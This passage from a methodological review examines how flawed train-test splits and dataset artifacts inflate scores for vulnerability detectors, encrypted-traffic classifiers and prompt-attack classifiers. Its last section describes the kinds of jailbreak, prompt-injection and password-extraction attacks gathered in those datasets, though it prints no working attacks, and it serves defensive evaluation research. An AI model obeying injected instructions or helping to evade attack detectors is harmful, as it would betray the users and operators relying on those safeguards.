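The linear classifier caught many more vulnerable snippets at the same false-alarm rate, with one eighteenth of the parameters. It cannot trace a value from the line that sets it to the line where it overflows a buffer. A high score on this dataset therefore doesn't require that kind of analysis.

Arp and colleagues also found artifacts such as buffer sizes that occurred almost only in safe code. Safe code contained 115 of the 116 arrays of size 32 and 96 of the 100 arrays of size 1,024. The researchers then estimated how much each token contributed to the network's decision. A placeholder for a number was among the ten most important tokens in 71% of snippets, and an opening bracket in 61%. They concluded that the network relies on combinations of artifacts.

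I would be an overstatement to call this proven.

Only 242 arrays have the unusual sizes of 32, 128 or 1,024, and the network's input doesn't include those sizes because placeholders replace the numbers. Short runs of tokens can also include real clues, such as a call to a risky copying function, so the linear classifier isn't strictly an artifact-only baseline.

The preprocessing is a clearer problem because it can remove the information needed to tell whether copied text fits in its buffer. Cutting a snippet to 50 tokens can remove the text's length, and a placeholder can hide the buffer's size. A model that still labels such snippets correctly must be using something else, though Arp and colleagues do not report how many snippets are affected.

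### How far word counts go

Risse and colleagues went further by training gradient boosting, a classifier made of many small decision trees, only on how many times each word occurs in a function. Word counts discard order, so they don't show whether a safety check comes before or after the operation it protects. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

The table compares its F1 with the best published results that they found. The fourth column gives the F1 of a rule that flags every function, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions. The last column comes from a manual review of 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset.

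| Dataset | Word counts | Best published result | Flag everything | Vulnerable labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 (DeepDFA) | 0.09 | 39% |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 (SNOPY) | 0.65 | 47% |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 (CodeT5 Small) | 0.10 | 65% |

These results differ more than the paper's summary suggests. On DiverseVul, word counts do hardly better than flagging every function as vulnerable. On Devign, their F1 is slightly lower than that of flagging every function, and the best published detector's is only slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative on Devign because nearly half of its functions are labeled vulnerable. Word counts reached 63% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best detector, PDBERT, and 52% for calling every function safe.

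If only 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul really are, a perfect detector would have a recall of 0.39 against those labels and, even with a precision of 1, an F1 of 0.56. The word-count classifier scored an F1 of 0.86, which requires a recall of at least 0.75, so it must have flagged many functions that are labelled vulnerable but are not. It had learned to predict how the dataset's creators assigned labels. DeepDFA's F1 of 0.96 has the same problem.

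From the same review, Risse and colleagues also argue that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for high scores, because a function's code alone does not show whether it is vulnerable. In all 151 of the truly vulnerable functions, the vulnerability depended on something outside the function, such as whether the calling code had already checked an input. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the reviewers could invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable.

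That goes too far, because evidence can be useful without being decisive. A function that doesn't check its input is presumably more likely to be vulnerable than one that does, even if the caller sometimes checks it instead. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that a simple model can exploit the datasets, not that the published detectors use spurious features.

### Testing a function against its own repair

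PrimeVul includes a test that removes most proxy features. It has 5,480 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one.

The vulnerable and fixed versions of a function come from the same project and file, and usually share a coding style and most of their words. A rule that uses only these shared properties gives both versions the same answer, so it gets no pairs right, however well it does on single functions. Unlike a group-disjoint split, testing on pairs can expose reliance on such an artifact even when it runs through the whole dataset.

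A detector can also flag both versions, clear both or get them the wrong way round. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, worked out what guessing would produce. If a model flags each function with probability p regardless of its content, then

P(correct) = P(reversed) = p(1 − p)

Guessing gets at most 25% of pairs right, when p is 0.5. It also reverses as many pairs as it gets right, so the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs is a better sign of skill than the share of correct pairs alone. The table gives results for the test pairs in Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul and for 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk drew from several sources.

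| Model | Pairs | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | PrimeVul | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mixed sources | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed sources | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |

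GPT-4 got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a modest sign of real discrimination. Ding and colleagues concluded that it did no better than guessing, and it did get fewer pairs right than the guesser. Claude Opus 4.8 shows clearer discrimination, with about nine correct pairs for every reversed pair. Its main failure is giving both versions the same answer, which it did for 80% of pairs.

Scores on single functions hide this failure. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of seven commercial and large open models on the mixed pairs, at 0.67. Flagging every function gives the same score when half of them are vulnerable. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs it classified correctly.

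Supplying security knowledge does not solve the problem either. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used PrimeVul's pairs to compare detectors that look up descriptions of known vulnerabilities before deciding. In a separate analysis of the detectors' components, the model got only 51% of pairs correct even when it was given the right knowledge directly.

Pairs are a strong but incomplete control, because the repair itself can reveal which version is safe. It often adds a check, which makes the safe version longer. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also tested pairs of matched length, where the task was to pick the more vulnerable version and chance is 50%. Weighted word counts were right 64% of the time. A simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations was right 78% of the time, but its signal followed the code that repairs add. It may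 have learned that extra checks mean safe code, which is often true, rather than learning to recognise the vulnerability.

A low pair score doesn't show that a model is useless for finding vulnerabilities, either. These tests give it one function without the surrounding program, so they don't measure what it could do with access to the whole codebase.

### How common the faults are

Other security research has these problems too. Arp and colleagues looked for ten faults in the 30 papers they reviewed, and found data snooping in 73% of them and spurious correlations in 20%. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

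In *Chasing Shadows*, a later review concerning language models, written for a February 2026 security conference, Evertz, Risse and colleagues examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024. They judged data leakage to be at least likely in 47 (65%), although another passage gives 57%. Only 15 of the 47 were clear cases and 5 were partial. The other 27 were "likely", a label that covers cases such as test data that was already public when the model's developers gathered their training data. Spurious correlations were at least likely in 31% of the papers but clearly present in only four.

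The two reviews do not show a trend, because they define leakage differently and cover different kinds of work. Several researchers, including Arp, took part in both. The figure for spurious correlations is equally uncertain in both reviews.

Evertz and colleagues also measured how leakage affects scores. They trained CodeT5+, a language model for code, separately on 60% of Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, tested it on another 20% of each, and then added growing portions of the test set to the training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as more was added. At that rate, BigVul's 12.7% of copied functions would raise F1 by roughly 0.05 to 0.07. This estimate comes from other datasets, but it supports the view that exact copies caused only a small part of the fall in score from BigVul to PrimeVul.

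In a test for memorisation of PrimeVul, seven commercial and open language models received the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 commit messages, and none could reproduce the rest of any of them. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a model could still have learned from public discussion that a particular function once had a vulnerability.

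## Encrypted traffic: the same model under different splits

Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, but not its size, direction and timing. Traffic classifiers use these to work out which app, website or malicious program produced the traffic. Security teams can use such classifiers to find infected machines, and censors can use them to decide what to block. Published scores are often between 95% and 99%. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) measured how much such scores depend on the train-test split.

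### Packets, flows and captures

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which encryption hides, and a header, which stays readable. The header gives the addresses of the two computers and their port numbers, which direct the data to the right program. A flow is the set of packets, in both directions, that share the same two addresses, two ports and transport protocol. Opening one web page usually creates several flows. A capture is a recording of the traffic passing one point in a network and can hold thousands of flows.

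At the start of an encrypted connection, the user's device normally sends the name of the server it is connecting to, such as example.com, in clear text in a field called the server name indication (SNI). A newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides this name, but many connections still expose it.

Researchers often build a dataset by recording one app at a time and giving every flow in the capture that app's label. An 80/20 random split of a capture with 2,000 flows puts about 1,600 in the training set and 400 in the test set. All 2,000 come from the same device and network connection, and perhaps the same video or game. A model can therefore score well on the test set by recognising the recording rather than the app. Removing near-duplicates may not help, because two flows from one recording can differ in every packet and still share these conditions.

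### Two datasets, four splits

Sharma and colleagues trained one neural network, FlowCon-X, on the same flows with the same code and settings, and changed only the split. FlowCon-X receives packet sizes, directions and timings, along with totals for the flow, but no fields that show where the flow came from, such as the addresses, the server name or the capture. For comparison, they ran AppScanner, a 2016 method that fits a random forest to summary statistics of packet sizes.

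The first dataset, 5G Traffic, has 75 captures of 15 apps on a commercial mobile network, with one app in each capture. The task is to sort 164,348 flows into six types of service, such as live streaming and video conferencing. The second, CESNET-QUIC22, comes from four weeks of QUIC traffic on a national research network. QUIC is an encrypted transport protocol. Sharma and colleagues sampled 400 flows per category per day, which gave 201,600 flows in 18 categories.

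The table gives macro-F1. CESNET has no captures of single apps, so the second row keeps whole days together there.

| Split | 5G, FlowCon-X | 5G, AppScanner | CESNET, FlowCon-X | CESNET, AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Captures or capture days kept together | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| By time | 0.433 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| Servers kept together | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

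Keeping each capture on one side of the split lowered FlowCon-X's score by more than 0.42 on 5G Traffic. The equivalent change made no difference on CESNET, where only holding out servers lowered the score. The FlowCon-X figures are averages over eight training runs, and the statistical test shows that both drops occurred in all eight.

For the 5G data, the paper's table gives FlowCon-X a score of 0.433 under the split by time, but its text gives 0.391. Both are lower than the score with captures kept together. The recordings span five months, so app versions and network conditions also changed between training and test.

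In Sharma and colleagues' table, holding out servers lowered FlowCon-X's score from 0.992 to 0.637, most of the way to its score when each capture was kept entirely in training or test. This contradicts their conclusion that a server-disjoint split would control nothing on a dataset like 5G Traffic. Captures of different apps probably have few servers in common, so holding out a server also removes much of a capture from training.

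FlowCon-X had no direct access to which capture a flow came from, so it must have inferred this from the traffic itself. In a further experiment that supports this, Sharma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a flow's capture. Their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the largest capture by 0.28 when they used the flow's raw features, and by 0.29 when they used FlowCon-X's internal representation of the flow. A training component meant to remove this information had no clear effect at any of the five strengths tested. Deleting identifiers from the input is therefore not enough to stop a model from identifying the capture.

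### Two effects in one score

The 5G score of 0.567 also reflects a second difficulty. Several apps have only one or two captures, so keeping each capture's flows together can put a whole app on one side of the split. In one split, Zepeto was the only "metaverse" app in the training set, and every Roblox flow was in the test set. Six of the 15 apps had no test flows.

The drop from 0.992 therefore combines the effect of testing on new captures with the effect of testing on new apps. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, but the dataset does not let them separate the two effects. Separating them would require several captures of every app. One split could then hold out captures while keeping every app in training, and another could hold out whole apps. The difference between the two scores would measure the effect of testing on new apps.

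Gradient-boosted trees using only 13 totals and averages for each flow reached 0.849 on this split, compared with 0.567. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the service types differing mainly in how much data they move. When they changed the task to naming the app, the same method fell to 0.604, while trees using the first 20 packet sizes barely changed, from 0.703 to 0.694. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FlowCon-X, because most of its main runs were still improving when training stopped. Still, the near tie between FlowCon-X and AppScanner under the random split does not show how differently methods perform when flows from the same capture stay together.

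### Where a random split costs nothing

The CESNET results are the strongest evidence in favour of random splits. FlowCon-X scored between 0.779 and 0.781 whether Sharma and colleagues split the flows at random, by time, by capture day or by client (the user's address). These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The client split is the most informative because a third of the 48,072 client addresses appear on more than one day, so splitting by day had left many clients in both the training and test sets. Separating them made no meaningful difference to the score.

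If the flows are independent in the ways that matter for the task, a random split is a valid test of performance on more traffic of the same kind. It also keeps every category in both sets in the right proportion, and no app is accidentally left out of training, as Roblox was. A blanket rule against random splits would lose these advantages in such cases with no gain in accuracy.

The sampling may have created some of the independence that this defence relies on. Sharma and colleagues kept only one flow in several hundred. If one visit to a website produced 20 flows, usually at most one would have entered the dataset, so a random split would rarely put flows from the same visit in both the training and test sets. They also took 400 flows from each category every day, so the day alone cannot predict the category. A random split might still inflate the score of a classifier trained and tested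 on all the flows.

Four weeks is also too short to show much decline in the model's performance. When Sharma and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of the flows and tested on later days, the score rose from 0.768 to 0.791. They withdrew their claim that the model resists change over time because the data could not have disproved it.

The score of 0.78 may be a fair forecast for an operator whose users keep visiting the same large services. The server-disjoint score of 0.588 is more relevant to new services, and to malware detection, because attackers can move to new servers.

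### Testing one identifier at a time

A developer needs to know which groups to keep on the same side of the split before trusting any of these scores. Sharma and colleagues propose single-identifier probes, a simple form of artifact-only baseline. They fit a small decision tree to one provenance field, such as the server address, and score it under each split, which takes seconds. A high score means that the field alone still predicts the label under that split.

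| Dataset | Field given to the tree | Split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | Server address | Random | 0.999 |
| 5G | Capture | Random | 0.983 |
| 5G | Capture | Captures kept together | 0.000 |
| 5G | Server address | Captures kept together | 0.765 |
| 5G | Destination port | Captures kept together | 0.598 |
| CESNET | Server address | Random | 0.772 |
| CESNET | Server address | Servers kept together | 0.026 |
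| CESNET | Server name | Random | 0.967 |
| CESNET | Server name | Servers kept together | 0.791 |

Always guessing the most common class gives a baseline for these scores. CESNET's 18 categories are equally common, so always guessing the same one gives a precision of 1/18 and a recall of 1 for that category, for an F1 of 2/19, or about 0.105. The F1 is 0 for the other 17 categories, so the macro-F1 is 0.105/18, or about 0.006. On 5G Traffic with captures kept together, the baseline is 0.056.

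The capture probe scored 0.000, below that floor. Sharma and colleagues read this as proof that the grouping worked, and it does confirm that no capture appears in both the training and test sets. But an uninformative field should produce a score near 0.056. A score of zero means the tree misclassified practically every test flow, possibly because of how it handles capture numbers absent from training.

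Their proposed rule has three steps:

1. Fit a probe to every identifier in the dataset under every candidate split.
2. Choose the split under which all the probes fall towards the floor.
3. Publish the probe scores with the classifier's results.

According to Sharma and colleagues, a dataset cannot support the claim if no split gives every probe a low score. They say the rule selects either a split that keeps captures together or a split by time for 5G Traffic, and a split that keeps servers together for CESNET. Taken literally, however, the rule rejects both the capture split and the server split on their own figures. With captures kept together on 5G Traffic, the server address alone still scores 0.765, well above FlowCon-X. With servers kept together on CESNET, the server name still scores 0.791.

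A softer version of the rule would choose the split that lowers the probe scores most and report the scores that remain. That would work better, but it still needs judgement, because an app may well use the same servers next month, making the address a real clue for an operator who can see it. A high probe score also doesn't show that a classifier uses the probed field, particularly if the field is missing from its input. The rule comes from two datasets, which Sharma and colleagues accept is too few to establish it in general.

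### When the server name supplies the answer

The server-name probe scores 0.967 on CESNET because the dataset's publishers derived the labels from the server names. The task is therefore to predict the label derived from the name without seeing the name, which is sensible for a network where Encrypted Client Hello hides it. But if the publishers assigned the wrong category to a name, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

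A score above 0.967 is probably possible on this dataset, although Sharma and colleagues call that figure the ceiling for any result. If the name fully determines the label, a complete lookup table would score 1, and the missing 0.033 presumably comes from the tree's limited depth or from names absent from training. The probe measures how closely the labels follow the names and doesn't check whether the labels are true.

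A more direct fault occurs when the classifier's input includes the server name. In *SoK*, a review of classifiers that read raw traffic, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) report that setting up a connection takes about 162 bytes and the message containing the server name typically takes another 600. A classifier that reads more than the first 700 bytes of a flow will therefore usually receive the name. Many of the classifiers in the review read 784 bytes or more.

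Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained two well-known classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, on ten classes from each of two datasets, with different fields masked. Replacing the hardware addresses, network addresses and ports with random values lowered average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51 for ET-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.62 for YaTC. Masking the server name as well had little further effect. For inputs taken from the start of a flow, accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.16 for ET-BERT and from 0.44 to 0.38 for YaTC.

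Exposing the name can still inflate a classifier's score. ET-BERT's input was probably too short to reach the name, and browsers put it in different places within the message. But on data like CESNET's, a classifier that did receive it could score 0.967 without learning anything about traffic patterns. Removing the name takes little effort, and *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removes it for every method it compares on recent encryption protocols. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) also removes fields that reveal the label, but it still relies on a single 8:1:1 train-validation-test split for each dataset.

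### Splitting packets instead of flows

Some classifiers label individual packets, and splitting packets at random creates a stronger leak than splitting flows at random. Most web traffic has traditionally used TCP, a transport protocol that numbers the bytes it sends. Each connection starts from a random number between 0 and about 4.3 billion and counts up. A flow that sends 100,000 bytes in one direction covers only about one part in 43,000 of that range, so two packets with similar numbers almost certainly belong to the same flow. If one is in the training set, a model can copy its label to the other.

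*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then adapted to a labelled task, in this case identifying which of 120 websites produced the traffic. The table gives accuracy. In the last column, each model received several packets from a flow instead of one.

| Model | Single packets, split at random | Single packets, flows kept together | Whole flows, flows kept together |
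|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 55.3% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 77.3% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 78.3% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 71.4% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 90.8% |

The first two columns differ in the amount of training data as well as in the split. Zhao and colleagues cut every website's training data to the size of the smallest website's when they kept flows together, but not when they split at random. Some of ET-BERT's 69-point fall may therefore come from having less training data. In a related test on whole flows, ET-BERT improved when they removed this restriction, though they do not report by how much.

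An experiment within the random split gives cleaner evidence. Zhao and colleagues replaced the byte numbers and timestamps in the test packets with random values, and ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%, which shows that the trained model depended on those fields. When they also randomised the fields in the training set, ET-BERT learned other patterns and reached 52.2%. At least 45 points of the original score thus depended on fields that mainly identify the flow. The remaining gap between 52.2% and 28.0% could come from other leaks or from the difference in training data.

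The ranking also changed. netFound was the worst of the five on randomly split packets but the best on whole flows, at 90.8%. A low score on single packets therefore doesn't prove that encrypted traffic can't be classified, because one packet contains much less information than a flow.

Even when all of a flow's packets stay on the same side of the split, a classifier can use the server address as a proxy for the class, because many flows go to the same server. On the website task, a random forest using header fields had a macro-F1 of 78.0% with the addresses and 39.4% without them. Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, kept 77.3% accuracy under this per-flow split, far more than the other models. But with its pre-trained part frozen, removing the addresses lowered its macro-F1 from 63.7% to 13.0%. Its robustness to the per-flow split depends heavily on recognising servers, and a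 server-disjoint split would probably reduce its score sharply.

Counting unique identifiers can exaggerate how much they would help a model classify new flows. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) examined ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used dataset of app traffic, and found that on average 87% of an app's combinations of two ports and a protocol occur in no other app. It concludes that a model could recognise apps from these combinations alone. This is true when packets from the same flow are in both the training and test sets. But devices usually pick one of the two ports more or less at random for each connection, so most combinations would be unique even if ports had no relation to the app. A combination in the training set doesn't help a model classify a new flow that has a different one. The 87% therefore mostly reflects the leak in packet-level splits,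 although a fixed port that only one app uses would still be a clue.

*NetCoFi* (2026) keeps each flow's packets in the same split even when it classifies single packets, which removes this leak. Splitting by flow cannot fix a dataset whose classes come from different sources, such as USTC-TFC2016, a common benchmark for detecting malware traffic. Sharma and colleagues rejected it for their study because its benign traffic came from a simulation device and its malware traffic from real networks. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found that 94.7% of its sessions are not encrypted.

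Zhao and colleagues tested the same five models on this dataset with flows kept together and the pre-trained part of each model fixed. The models separated malware from benign traffic with 97.6% to 100% accuracy. With the same restriction, they identified the correct website for only 1.9% to 29.7% of packets. Two classes are much easier to tell apart than 120, and malware traffic may itself be distinctive. But a model that had only learned to recognise simulated traffic would also score near 100% on the malware task.

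### Ranking suspect fields

Probes require someone to choose which identifiers to test, and a packet can have hundreds of fields. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank all the fields by how strongly each is associated with the label, without training a classifier. Their measure starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing field X reduces uncertainty about label Y. A field with many different values can seem informative by chance, so they use an adjusted version:

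AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and E[I] is the mutual information expected after shuffling the labels. A score near 0 means no more association than chance, and 1 means that each determines the other. An expert then sorts the highest-scoring fields into three groups. The first contains identifiers that reveal the label, such as addresses, ports and the server name. The second contains fields such as TCP's byte numbers and timestamps. Their absolute values identify a connection, but their changes from packet to packet carry useful information, so Wang and colleagues suggest keeping only the changes. The third contains fields that mostly reflect network conditions.

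The size of TCP's receive window, which limits how much data can be in transit, belongs to the third group. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. The distribution of window sizes differed far more between the two networks than the distribution of packet lengths did (a divergence of 2.36 versus 0.06). A classifier that relies on window size may therefore fail when the network changes.

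The adjustment can give low scores to the identifiers that matter most here. Suppose eight equally common server addresses belong to two equally common apps, four to each. The address determines the app perfectly, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the address has an entropy of 3 bits. In a large dataset the chance term is close to zero, so the score is about 1/3. A field with two equally common values that matches the label only 85% of the time scores about 0.39 and ranks higher. A decision-tree probe would give the address a perfect score. The ranking can also miss fields that predict the label only in combination, so it is better for finding suspicious fields than for ruling fields out.

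Wang and colleagues then masked suspect fields on six datasets and retrained two classifiers, NetMamba and a decision tree. Setting the addresses and ports to zero lowered accuracy for both classifiers on all six. They write that removing the server name also consistently reduced accuracy. In their results table, however, setting the name to zero raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, for example from 96.2% to 97.8% on traffic from the Surfshark VPN service.

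These accuracies come from 8:1:1 splits within each dataset, so any artifact that remains after masking still helps the models on the test set. NetMamba kept 97.3% accuracy on the website data with addresses and ports masked. It may have learned real traffic patterns, or it may have switched to other artifacts of how the traffic was recorded. Testing the masked models on captures, servers or networks absent from training would help distinguish these explanations.

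## Prompt-attack classifiers: holding out whole datasets

The data for prompt-attack classifiers often has the same problem as USTC-TFC2016, whose two classes come from different sources. Developers usually pool public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, Fomin (2026) measured how such classifiers score when a whole dataset is left out of training.

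Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. There are four kinds of attack. Some are plain requests for harmful content. Jailbreaks try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, for example through role-play. Prompt injections include "indirect" ones hidden in emails, tables or the output of software tools. Extraction attacks try to obtain hidden information such as a password.

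The classifiers are linear probes. Each layer of a language model represents every token in a prompt as a list of numbers called activations. Fomin took the 4,096 activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message and fitted a logistic regression to them. The regression turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the prompt is an attack.

### Sources with only one class

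Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets. Six contain only attacks, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both. In the attack-only datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the class. For example, every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling the model to guard the word LIGHTHOUSE. A classifier that recognises this system prompt can label about 10,000 attacks correctly without using the text of the attacks themselves.

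Based on the published counts, a rule that predicts the more common label in each prompt's source would make no mistakes on the 11 single-class datasets and 10,584 on the other six, for an accuracy of 89.9%. Scoring each prompt by the share of attacks in its source would give an AUC of 0.974. So under a random split, an artifact-only baseline that never sees the text comes close to the probe's AUC of 0.996. This baseline can't classify prompts from a new source, because it has no label counts for that source.

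The extreme case is a pool of just two datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, each time using one collection of malicious prompts and one of benign prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but they caught 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench, two attack collections they weren't trained on.

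Random flagging would have caught about half, so the probes had learned something that misled them. One plausible explanation is grammatical form. The benign training set, Alpaca, consists of instructions, while one of the two malicious sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions. A probe that learned "questions are malicious" would miss AdvBench's attacks, which are mostly phrased as instructions. Consistent with this, the lowest scores came from probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions. A naive Bayes classifier on short word sequences also did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, usually scoring above 95%, so high scores there require little understanding of harm.

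### Leave-one-dataset-out

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation prevents a classifier from using what it has learned about a particular source. Fomin's procedure was as follows:

1. Remove one of the 17 datasets from the pool.
2. Train a classifier on the other 16.
3. Score every prompt in the removed dataset.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.
5. Calculate accuracy for each dataset, counting a score of 0.5 or more as an attack, and a single AUC over all 105,034 scores.

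The method is standard in research on domain generalisation, which studies how well models perform on new kinds of data. Fomin's contribution was to apply it to datasets of prompt attacks and compare the results with those from five-fold cross-validation on four language models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
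| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be about 16.9, based on the two AUCs beside it, but the discrepancy is harmless. The four models score within 0.003 of one another under cross-validation, but the best and worst differ by 0.091 under LODO.

Six datasets have official test sets, so accuracy can be compared source by source. The first column below gives the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on other prompts from the same source.

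| Dataset | Same source in training | Source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different prompts, because the official test sets are separate from the pool that Fomin used for LODO. The small gap for deepset is also uncertain, since its test set has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 points. The larger gaps are far outside sampling error. The fall for Enron, a collection of ordinary business email, reflects a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.8% to 17.4%.

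The Llama-3.1-8B probe's LODO accuracy on the attack-only datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, whose attacks are embedded in the responses of software tools. A high score with one language model does not reliably predict a high score with another. The Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of InjecAgent's attacks. Reading the activations at a different token of the same prompt raised the Llama probe's accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered its accuracy on LLMail, a collection of email injections, from 71% to 29%.

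This variation makes the average much less certain than it looks. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats the 105,034 prompts as independent. But a claim about the next unfamiliar dataset rests on a sample of 17 datasets. Their mean accuracy is 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Even if they were a random sample of all such datasets, the standard error of that mean would be about 4 points.

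Other groups have since found gaps of similar size. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied Fomin's protocol to 29 datasets, and its best probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) held out each of seven safety benchmarks on nine language models, and the methods it compared had average AUCs between 0.842 and 0.898. In the same paper, a probe that uses only the difference between the average attack and the average benign prompt did worse than a trained linear probe on familiar benchmarks but matched it on held-out ones, where both had an AUC of 0.889.

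### Recognising the dataset

Fomin trained a second classifier to test whether a prompt's source dataset could be predicted from the activations. Torralba and Efros introduced this kind of dataset-identity classifier for photographs in 2011, under the name "Name That Dataset". *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated their test with modern neural networks, which correctly identified which of three large collections an image came from 84.7% of the time. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes the technique as a widely used measure of dataset bias, applied to data ranging from brain scans to text.

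Fomin's version named the right dataset for 89.1% of prompts when it used the final layer's activations, and for 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate neural network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for any one token. Fomin compares the 96.6% with 5.6%, the result of guessing evenly among 18 datasets. Always guessing the largest dataset, BIPIA, would be right about 14% of the time, which is a better baseline but hardly changes the conclusion.

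As with the probes of single traffic identifiers, a high score at telling datasets apart doesn't show that the attack classifier uses a prompt's source, because datasets can differ for good reasons. Emails look different from questions about hardwood floors, and even a perfect attack detector could work from activations that distinguish the two just as well. If no classifier could tell the datasets apart, that would be more conclusive, because recognising the source could not then explain a high score at detecting attacks.

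### Coefficient retention

Fomin then tried to identify the features that depend on particular datasets. A linear classifier gives each SAE feature j a coefficient w_j, its weight in the final sum. Let w_j^(−i) be the coefficient after retraining without dataset i. The retention score is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

A score near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A score near 0 means at least one omission removes nearly all of that weight, and a negative score means at least one omission changes its sign. The following invented example has three datasets.

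| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to ignore instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Email headings | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

Removing B cuts the second feature's weight by four fifths. Presumably B contains malicious emails, and little else in the training data linked email headings to attacks.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 7 (14%) at 0.3 and 28 (56%) at 0.7. Most of the shortcuts came from single-class sources, including six from Mosscap and three from LLMail.

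Of the 14 features, eight fire about as often on benign prompts as on attacks, and six fire at least 1.5 times as often on attacks. Fomin calls the six context-dependent because they look like signs of attack until a particular dataset is left out. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. The number of context-dependent features is even more sensitive to the cut-off, falling from 11 at a required ratio of 1.0 to one at 2.0.

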